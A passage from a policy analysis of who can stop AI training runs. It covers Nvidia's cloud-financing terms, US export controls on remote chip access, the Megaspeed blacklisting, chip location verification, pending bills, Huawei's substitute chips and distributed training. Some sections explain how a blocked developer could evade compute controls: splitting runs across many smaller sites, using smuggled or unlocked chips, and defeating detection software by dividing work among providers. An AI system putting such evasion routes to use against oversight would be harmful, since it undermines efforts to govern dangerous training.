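A supplier further up the supply chain can also try to decide whom a cloud provider serves. In July 2026 Nvidia introduced a programme to help smaller cloud companies finance data centres. Nvidia commits to renting part of a new site's capacity and guarantees the owner a minimum revenue, which reassures the banks. In return, it takes a share of any revenue above that minimum. Its commitments totalled $36 billion by 26 July and typically last six years.

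In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some companies in the programme to lease its chips only to customers it approved. Nvidia also preferred them to divide capacity among several smaller AI companies rather than lease most of it to one large customer. Some providers objected that they should choose their own customers. According to the newspaper, Nvidia then paused some deals, partly because its own staff worried about competition law.

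Nvidia denied pausing the programme. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the business model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand" (*Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*). The reply doesn't address the claim about approving customers, so that claim rests on the newspaper's report.

If the report is right, Nvidia sought a say over the use of chips it had already sold, through a contract term rather than a lock in the hardware. Nvidia normally loses the power to exclude a user when the chips ship, and the term would have restored some of that power. But it would have applied only to companies that wanted Nvidia's financial backing, and the reported aims were commercial. A large provider such as Amazon, which can pay for its own data centres and designs some of its own chips, would have little reason to accept it.

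### What happens to a run when the provider cuts it off

The Independent Singapore's *Megaspeed customers may restore AI services within minutes* described how a cut-off could affect customers after the US government put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider, on its export blacklist in November 2026. A shop's chatbot could be back within minutes if a copy was already running elsewhere. A training run that stopped on day six would lose two days of work if its latest usable copy was from day four.

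Large developers generally save their progress more often than that, so the lost work is likely to be the smallest part of the problem if they can still reach the saved copy. Careful developers therefore keep copies with a second provider.

Next, the developer has to move its files. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up 16 bytes in the saved copy, including the extra numbers needed to resume training, the copy is 16 terabytes. Moving it with another 100 terabytes of training data would take about two and a half hours over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, and almost 11 days over one of 1 gigabit. This is a nuisance for a company that rents whole data centres, but it can avoid most of the delay by storing the data in two places beforehand.

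Finding equal capacity is much harder. The new chips must be free at the same time and have fast connections to each other. If they are a different make, engineers also have to adapt the software. Google Cloud warns that a customer's chip quota can exceed the number available at a location. For the largest runs, there may be only a handful of suitable sites in the world, and other developers already occupy them.

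Suppose a provider cuts off a developer's 100,000 chips on day 45 of a 90-day run, and the developer spends 30 days finding replacements but gets only 50,000. The second half of the run then takes 90 days instead of 45, so the model is ready on day 165. The provider has delayed the model by 75 days but has not prevented it. The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic between $3 billion and $5 billion in duplicate capacity, changes to its systems and slower service. That estimate was based on a rent of $1.25 billion a month, so it is probably too low for the enlarged deal.

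### Renting from one provider, from several, or from nobody

A developer that rents everything from one provider is in the weakest position. The provider can stop the developer's training, service to customers and access to stored files in a single step. The developer's protections are its contract, the provider's wish to keep the income, and any capacity the developer could find elsewhere, which may be very little if the market is as tight as it was in 2026.

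Anthropic spreads its work over several providers. The table's SpaceX figures come from the October filing. The other figures come from Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus, which CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* described in September.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Neither side can cancel except after a default |
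| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, to 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice, from 2027 |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion, to 2033 | Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to 2036 | Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion, to 2033 | Anthropic can leave only if Microsoft fails to correct a serious breach |

SpaceX can leave more easily than the other suppliers. The other contracts are more secure, but a customer's promise to pay doesn't determine when a provider may suspend the service, for instance over a breach of its terms of use. Anthropic warned investors that it would suffer if others "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its compute. It also noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, suppliers and competitors, so their interests may differ from its own.

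Even when a developer spreads its computing across several providers, a large run usually sits with one of them, and that provider can stop it. The developer can then restart from a saved copy at another provider's site by moving less urgent work out of the way. No single provider can therefore stop the developer from training a model at all, but all of them together could, and so could a government with the power to give orders to them all.

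Even Google, which can train on its own chips in its own data centres, rents some of its capacity. According to Cape Fear Advisors, it agreed in June to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026 until June 2029, and either side can cancel after the end of 2026. If SpaceX withdrew them, Google would lose some capacity but could keep training on its own chips, which no cloud provider can withdraw. A power company could still cut off the electricity, and a government could order Google to stop.

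Anthropic is moving some way in the same direction. Besides leasing equipment from Broadcom, it has begun a scheme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land, power and buildings and Anthropic leases the capacity from them. Where Anthropic runs the machines itself, a landlord that objected to one training run could no longer cancel that job and would have to switch off the building to stop it.

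## How do governments use suppliers to block access to computing power?

Governments seldom own the chips they want to keep from somebody, so they act through the companies that do. Their main tool is the export licence, a permission to ship or transfer a controlled item. The government decides who may have the item, and the supplier turns away everyone else.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes rules on which goods, destinations, users and uses need an export licence. The seller, such as Nvidia or the server maker Dell, checks each order against these rules and applies for a licence if the order needs one. The bureau then approves the sale, rejects it or attaches conditions. A seller that ships without a required licence risks fines, prosecution and the loss of its right to export.

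The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some chips eligible for case-by-case export licences to China if the supplier met certain requirements, such as independent testing in the United States before shipment. These conditions give the bureau more influence than a plain refusal would. The bureau can also act quickly by writing to one company to say that a particular sale now needs a licence. This is how it stopped Nvidia's sales of the H20, a chip designed for China, in April 2025.

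American rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, including those TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan. The rules still apply after the chips are built into a foreign-made server, so the bureau can require a licence when one Malaysian company passes such a server to another.

### How Chinese companies came to rent

In October 2023 the bureau required a licence to supply advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, even if the chips went to a third country. It was much less clear whether the rule covered renting. A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could pay a cloud provider in Malaysia to use them, without any chip entering China. Research cited in Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) estimated that about 24% of China's AI computing capacity was in such remote data centres.

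The Biden administration tried to control the worldwide spread of chips with the AI Diffusion Rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule sorted countries into tiers, required licences to export chips almost anywhere, and also controlled the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and for a year companies were unsure which older controls still applied.

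On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that the 2023 requirement applied to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operated, as CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains. This restated the government's veto over deliveries, but NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the guidance didn't require data centres to stop using chips they already had, so rented chips could keep running.

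### The rule of 16 November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the bureau released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. An interim final rule can take effect while the public is still able to comment on it, and this one did so three days later. It formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule and added section 744.24 to the export regulations.

Section 744.24 requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that they are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that gives, or will give, "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

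TPP stands for total processing performance, the bureau's measure of a chip's speed. It is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of binary digits in the values it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-digit values, so its score is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The number of H100s at the threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

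and the 758th chip takes the total over the limit. The National Law Review (2026) did the same sum for newer chips.

| Chip | TPP | Number needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The limit is less than half the 26.9 million TPP a year that each customer could have received without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, and far below the scale of frontier training. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, so they would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The limit therefore also restricts much work that isn't frontier training. It applies to the computing power a customer can use, almost regardless of purpose, so a Chinese company that only wants to serve a finished chatbot needs the same permission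 as one that wants to train a new model. The only exemption is for systems that do nothing except recommend products or content, such as those in online shops.

Splitting the work among several sites wouldn't help a developer much. The bureau adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that pool their resources, even if their only connection is digital. A developer that wanted to train one model on three groups of 700 chips at once would have to link them. It could use the groups one after another and carry the saved weights between them, but then at most 700 chips would be working at a time.

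#### Who has to refuse

The duty falls on everyone who handles the chips after they leave the factory: exporters, server makers, resellers and data-centre operators. It applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and there is no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

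Suppliers must also check whom their customers serve. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a case in the rule's preamble in which a data centre rents to a company from an unrestricted country, which then trains a model for a Chinese company. The exporter needs a licence here too if it has reason to know of the arrangement. An exporter must therefore ask a foreign data centre how it checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the bureau presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

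Data centres that already provide this much computing to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. The bureau will consider applications case by case.

The rule also covers a change of use after delivery. If an operator bought its chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the bureau treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission. Legally, the owner still needs approval for certain uses after the chips are installed, as if they had an operating licence. But the chips contain no lock to enforce this, so if the operator ignores the rule, they keep working, and the government has to discover the breach and punish the people responsible.

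#### Five countries and the chip factories

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. The bureau considers the risk of diversion unusually high there. The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier reports the shipments each month, according to a second National Law Review article on the rule (2026). The bureau also said it could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

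A Chinese company could avoid buying from Nvidia by designing its own chip and paying a foreign factory to make it. The rule makes this harder by requiring the factory to get a licence before it supplies certain advanced chips whose designer lacks approved or authorised status. TSMC could already refuse customers for its own reasons, but in such a case the US government would require it to refuse unless it had a licence.

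### Can the bureau regulate a rental?

Congress gave the bureau power over the export and transfer of goods, software and technology. A cloud customer receives only the results of a calculation, not any of these. The bureau once advised that "the service of providing computational capacity" fell outside its regulations. It also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over cloud access. WilmerHale's lawyers see this support as a sign that the bureau thought it needed a new law.

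The bureau defends the rule by saying that it still regulates the chip. A supplier needs permission to send an item for a forbidden use, and renting out the item's computing power is such a use. The rule describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". This argument seems reasonable for chips that have not yet shipped, since the bureau has long controlled exports by their intended use.

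The rule is harder to apply to chips that data centres installed lawfully years ago. WilmerHale notes that it requires the data centres' operators to obtain a licence within 90 days but doesn't specify which prohibition the licence would lift. The part of the rule that comes closest to stopping a training run already under way may therefore have the weakest legal basis.

The bureau also claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. It interprets chips as supplied "for an entity" if a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Companies that read the phrase more narrowly "should submit a voluntary self disclosure", the bureau says. The National Law Review's first article mocks this as a discovery that the ban had been there all along. Until a court decides, most suppliers will probably follow the broad reading, because they could lose far more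 than the sale if they guess wrong.

The bureau's announcement said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule. WilmerHale's lawyers take this as evidence that officials within the government disagreed about the rule as well.

### How suppliers responded

Within days, suppliers were refusing more shipments than the rule required. Nvidia told the manufacturers that build its chips into servers to stop shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story republished by CNA. Dell and Supermicro then told buyers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. Indian Defense News called the halt temporary, but the Financial Times' sources didn't know whether it was, and Nvidia declined to comment.

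Companies that sell Nvidia's chips also warned smaller cloud providers that they would lose access to the chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese companies. Mint reported this, citing a CNBC story based on two anonymous sources. Nvidia's earlier policy was to refuse customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

The warning goes further than section 744.24. Under that section, a data centre in Japan with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the threshold, or apply for a licence to rent out more. Under the sellers' terms, doing either would risk its supply of new chips.

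The halt is harder to judge. Sales to most buyers in the four countries now need a licence, so a seller that holds back servers until it has one is only obeying the rule. But the buyers were told that their orders would not be shipped, with no reported exception for American recipients, whom the rule exempts. Firmus Grid, a cloud company backed by Nvidia, had planned two data centres in Malaysia for OpenAI's use and agreed to rent capacity in the region to Meta. Indian Defense News expected such projects to face delays. It is unclear whether the exemption would cover them, because that depends on who counts as the recipient or end user when one company buys a server and another rents it. Brazil is subject to the same licence requirement but is not mentioned in the reports of the halt.

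Suppliers had good reasons to be cautious. An exporter cannot easily find out how much computing power a foreign data centre rents to each customer, and failing to find out counts against the exporter. A total ban on Chinese customers is much easier to check than a limit of 758 chips. Officials also gave little help. An executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply for the licence, which had caused "sheer chaos" in the region.

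Refusing may also have cost the sellers less than it seems, if they could find other buyers for the scarce chips. CNBC's sources said that sellers were already looking for other buyers, although Mint warns that those buyers might not take all the chips. The cloud companies had fewer alternatives. Aolani, a Singapore company, had planned to provide computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Some banks stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project, and ByteDance might drop the deal.

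Suppliers refused more business than the rule required because the government made them liable for customers they could not fully see. But the government did not choose whom the extra refusals would affect. If the reports are right, some of them affected American companies' plans and small Chinese customers that the rule did not restrict.

### Megaspeed and the blacklist

The bureau can also restrict specific companies and people, rather than specific uses, by adding them to its Entity List. Suppliers then need a special licence to deal with them. On 23 November the bureau added Megaspeed, a cloud provider and Nvidia partner, along with six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

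Suppliers now need a licence to send the seven companies anything under American export control, and the bureau will refuse applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. The listing includes no claim that any diversion took place. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls. According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which called its inclusion a mistake.

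Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the U.S. government blacklisted the company. U.S. authorities opened an investigation in 2024 and, in May 2025, asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month, as Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports. A supplier can stop selling to a customer as soon as it becomes suspicious, but its refusal doesn't bind other suppliers, so Megaspeed could still try to buy Nvidia servers from a reseller. The blacklisting also closed off resellers, at least those that obey it.

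The delay became a political issue in November after a scandal over links between Nvidia's management and Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned whether Nvidia had known its client, and that Democratic lawmakers began to investigate whether Nvidia had influenced the Commerce Department's inquiry. A government that relies on a supplier for enforcement also relies on it for much of the evidence, and the supplier may have earned a lot from the sales in question.

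The listing stops new deliveries to Megaspeed and probably makes spare parts and some software harder to get, but it doesn't switch off the chips the company already has. Its existing data centres could therefore run for a long time, with gradually more faults. To stop them sooner, the government would need help from whoever owns the buildings or supplies the power.

### A chip's location is only information

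Smuggling is hard to detect because a seller normally can't tell where a chip is after delivery. Location verification would let the seller or a government check. One method measures how long the chip takes to answer a signed message from a computer at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within two milliseconds, it is no more than about 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer.

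A fast answer proves that the chip is nearby, provided that nobody has copied its private key. Network congestion or deliberate delay by the owner can also slow an answer, so a slow answer is only weak evidence that the chip is far away. The method therefore works best if owners have to prove that a chip is where they said it would be, and a missing answer counts as a failure.

Nvidia introduced a related service, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Data-centre operators can choose to install its software, which reports the condition, power use and location of their chips. Nvidia says the software can only read this information and its chips contain no kill switch. The service is useful to an honest operator who wants to keep track of thousands of expensive chips, but a smuggler would not install the software.

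Even perfect location verification would not stop a chip from working. If a check showed that 1,000 chips meant for Malaysia were in China, the seller could refuse the buyer's next order and the government could open a case, but the chips would keep running. To stop them, something they need, such as the renewal of an operating licence, would have to depend on the result of the check.

Location verification would not detect the practice that the November rule addresses, either. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips are where their owner said they would be. The government needs to know who is using them, and only the data centre and its customers can provide that information.

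### Four bills in Congress

Four bills would change what American suppliers have to refuse.

The Chip Security Act would require location verification on export-controlled chips and make exporters tell the bureau if they learn that a chip has been diverted or tampered with. The version introduced in 2025 would also have officials study other measures, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. That study could lead to a lock in the chip, but the bill itself would not require one.

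Under the AI Overwatch Act, Congress would review proposed sales of the most advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it reviews large arms sales, and could block a sale by joint resolution. Congress as well as the executive branch could then veto a sale, but Congress's veto would be fairly weak, because the president can veto a joint resolution and would usually want to if his own administration had approved the sale. Congress would therefore normally need two-thirds of both chambers to block a sale, and it has never stopped an arms sale by joint resolution.

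The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. If they declined, the American government could extend its own rules to their companies. ASML, a Dutch company, would then have to refuse customers because of an American decision.

The Remote Access Security Act would state explicitly that the bureau may control cloud access to chips, which would settle much of the argument over section 744.24. According to Mint, Nvidia warned customers that the act could expose cloud providers and their clients to legal action.

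None of the four was law on 4 December 2026. Press reports from 3 and 4 December described the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act as cleared for the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Lawmakers could still reword or remove them before a final vote. The Remote Access Security Act had passed the House of Representatives and was waiting for the Senate. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

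### A foreign buyer and a domestic run

All these measures restrict computing power according to who receives it, not whether the planned model would be dangerous. They leave an American developer free to train on chips that a Chinese one cannot have. The National Law Review's first article says the November rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 chips in Texas would fall outside section 744.24.

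To veto a training run by a developer in their own country, officials would need the authority to order a chip maker, cloud provider or power company to stop serving that developer. No current law in the United States, the European Union or China appears to expressly give them that authority.

American export law covers exports and what happens to the goods abroad. President Biden's 2023 order, which is no longer in force, only required developers to report their largest training runs, not to ask permission. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress renews periodically, has let presidents decide which orders a company fills first and allocate scarce materials for national defence. A president might try to use it to direct chips away from a developer, but none has, and it would be a strange use of a law meant to increase production.

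The nearest thing to such an order came from the Defense Department in February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. Amazon and Google, which host Anthropic, are both military contractors, so his statement, taken literally, would have cut off most of Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic went to court and argued that the law covered only contractors' work for the department. Its hosts kept serving it, and it signed its first lease with SpaceX in May.

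The European Union's AI Act places its duties on the developer. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise, and the developer must notify the European Commission. The Commission can demand safety measures, restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. A developer that expected such restrictions might abandon a run, but the act gives the Commission no power to make a cloud provider stop one.

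China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt research that a company keeps to itself, so a developer needs approval to launch a chatbot but not to train the model behind it. The government can probably do more than the written law suggests. Chinese officials have told companies which foreign chips to avoid, and the state owns the main telecommunications companies, which are also large cloud providers. Beijing could probably stop a particular training run with a few instructions to suppliers, without publishing a rule.

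## What can a blocked developer do instead?

A developer that loses a supplier will look for a substitute, so a veto's effect is limited to what the developer loses by using the substitute. Whether that is enough depends on the veto holder's aim. A government that wants time to write rules may be satisfied with delaying the leading developer by a year, and a veto can do that even if a slow, expensive substitute exists. A government that considers some level of AI ability too dangerous for anyone has to keep every developer from reaching it, including those that can wait ten years, so the same substitute would eventually defeat its veto.

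The largest training run of known size used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. It produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Musk's AI company. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so a run that size needs about 161,000 H100s for three months. Developers seldom publish such figures, and some newer models have probably used more.

### Buying from somebody else

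If only Nvidia refused to serve a developer, the developer could buy other chips. The table uses Voronoi's figures for the last quarter of 2025. The last column divides each designer's shipments by 161,000 to show how many Grok 4-sized runs those chips could support at once.

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped in the quarter | Grok 4-sized runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 18 |
| Google | 976,000 | 6 |
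| AMD | 226,000 | 1.4 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 1.4 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 0.8 |

Google's output has grown quickly since then. Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Together they had the computing power of two million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments.

However, Google and Amazon keep many of their chips for themselves and have promised others to customers such as Anthropic, so a new buyer would have to wait. It would also have to adapt its software. Hugging Face found that many leading developers had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips, while few besides Google had used TPUs. There was no sign of what hardware was used for at least 40% of the top models, so the real number of TPU users may be higher. Anthropic already uses chips from Nvidia, Google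 and Amazon, so it could probably cope with losing one supplier more easily than a developer that had only used Nvidia's chips.

Switching to another chip designer does not help if the factory refuses to make the chips. TSMC makes the leading chips of the first four companies in the table, and the American government has authority over their export. If either one cut off a foreign developer, the developer would have to turn to Huawei, which has itself been cut off.

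### Huawei after TSMC

In May 2020 the US government began requiring a licence for foreign factories to use American technology to make chips designed by Huawei. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last deliveries that September. Huawei had just spent a quarter as the world's largest smartphone seller, and TSMC made Huawei's best phone processor on its newest process, at 5 nanometres.

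Huawei had stockpiled chips, but not enough to keep its phone business at the same size. In November 2020 it sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, so that Honor could buy chips again. Huawei's revenue fell 29%, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. Some of the fall came from losing Honor's sales, though Huawei is unlikely to have sold the brand without the cut-off.

Huawei returned to advanced phones in August 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro. TechInsights took one apart and found that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process. Three years after losing TSMC, Huawei had a domestic substitute a generation behind what it had used in 2020. Its revenue reached 862 billion yuan in 2024, slightly below the level before the cut-off.

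AI chips are harder to replace. They are larger than phone processors, so a flaw in the silicon is more likely to ruin one. They also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. China has only recently begun to make this memory in quantity. Epoch AI estimated how Huawei's output in 2026 would compare with Nvidia's.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
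| Combined power in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of one leading chip, in 4-bit operations per second | 2 × 10^15 | 13.5 × 10^15 |

Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

Huawei could do even less alone than this record suggests. Its main AI chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, two South Korean companies, so the cut-off was never complete. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign memory stacks before American controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips that year use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and another 750,000 use a slower kind that China can make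 more easily. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huawei is more optimistic. In September 2026 it said its next chip, the Ascend 960, would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). But it also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

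#### Training on the substitute

Huawei's chips have worked better for running finished models than for training new ones. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which it had adapted to run on Huawei's chips. Hugging Face found only one notable developer, Zhipu, that had documented training on Huawei's chips. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If the claim is true, training on domestic chips is further along than DeepSeek's failure suggests.

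Huawei's largest known site for AI, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest site in November 2026. But if Horinger's chips reached 40% of their peak speed, they could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about 180 days. Huawei's less mature software would probably make the run slower. The cut-off has left China far behind the leader, but it hasn't clearly prevented a run of that size.

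The cut-off also gave Huawei customers it might not otherwise have had. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise by at least 60% in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Nvidia's chief executive said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. A supplier that refuses to sell to a whole country gives every developer there a reason to help a rival improve, so using the veto is likely to weaken it.

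For now, Chinese developers would gain much more from permission to buy American chips again. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s, an improved version of the H100, would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029.

### Using chips that are already in place

A developer that is refused new chips can still use its old ones. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is enough for six to fifteen training runs the size of Grok 4's at once, if it used the chips for nothing else. But a developer that received no more chips would fall behind competitors that did. OpenAI's computing power, for example, has grown about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI.

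Some developers also have chips that rival governments tried to keep from them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total computing power. A company that held all of them could carry out four training runs the size of Grok 4's at once, but they are spread among many buyers. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gave an earlier estimate of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, which isn't directly comparable because it covered only 2024 and counted chips of any speed. Both ranges are wide, which shows how little anyone knows about where chips go after delivery.

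#### A hypothetical stock of unlocked chips

Suppose that from 1 January 2027 every new AI chip had a lock that required an operating licence, and that nobody added locks to older chips. If the world's installed computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, unlocked chips would provide 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, of that power after one year, 16% after two and 6.4% after three.

A growth rate of 2.5 is slightly too low, because it is Epoch AI's estimate for the computing power added each quarter, and the installed total has grown faster. The total tripled in 2025 to about 15 million H100-equivalents, about 10 million of them new. If additions grew 2.5-fold in 2026, they would add 25 million and bring the total to 40 million, 2.7 times the previous year's. The same growth in 2027 would add 62.5 million and multiply the total by 2.6. A rate of 2.6 is therefore a better estimate for the first year of the lock.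 Epoch AI's average since 2022 is 3.3, but this includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT appeared.

| Yearly growth of the total | Unlocked after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 2.6-fold | 38% | 15% | 5.7% |
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 9% | 2.8% |

Whatever the growth rate, about 40 million unlocked H100-equivalents would remain, minus those that broke down. That is enough for about 250 simultaneous runs the size of Grok 4's. A few large companies would own most of the chips and have other work for them, but a developer would need less than half a percent of the stock for one such run.

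The falling share matters more for a run at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, frontier runs would grow from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to about 6 × 10^28 in three years. A run of that size would need 20 million H100s for 90 days, which is half of all unlocked chips, and no developer is likely to assemble so many. A lock on new chips could therefore give its key-holders control over the frontier within a few years, though developers could still use old chips for runs of today's size.

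### Joining several sites

A developer that cannot get one large site may be able to use several smaller ones. In ordinary training, all the chips combine their results after every step, and a step may take only a few seconds. Distant sites can combine results less often if each has its own copy of the model. Each site trains its copy for hundreds of steps, then the sites average their changes and continue from the result.

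Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each. Sending all of them to another site over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange weights after every step, the chips are idle most of the time. If the sites exchange weights only every 500 steps, the exchange adds about 3% to the running time. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the developer may need more steps to reach the same quality.

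The largest known training runs split across data centres come from companies with their own fast networks. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its leading model of 2023, across several of its data centres. By outside estimates, that run used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used for Grok 4. OpenAI said it trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, across several data centres, but did not publish the compute. Neither company said how far apart the sites were.

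Training runs over the ordinary internet have been much smaller. Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens and by six. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, using chips on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion weights, was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, but still about a thousandth of what Grok 4 took.

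Scher and Thiergart expect that a country secretly breaking an agreement would spread its training across many sites. They suggest that sites with 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together. A run the size of Grok 4's would then need 33 of these sites. Inspectors might then have to monitor fairly small data centres. Ansari describes software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but its accuracy falls when a customer divides the work among several providers.

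Splitting a training run across several sites protects a developer from being blocked by a single landlord or power company, and from rules that apply only to large sites. It doesn't give the developer more chips or remove the need for operating licences. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden sites because many data centres could act as one.

### Needing less compute

A blocked developer can also try to get the same result from fewer operations. DeepSeek's V4, for example, has up to a trillion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, according to Tom's Hardware. A trillion-weight model that used every weight would need about 27 times as many operations per token. The real saving is smaller, because a model that uses every weight could match V4 with fewer than a trillion.

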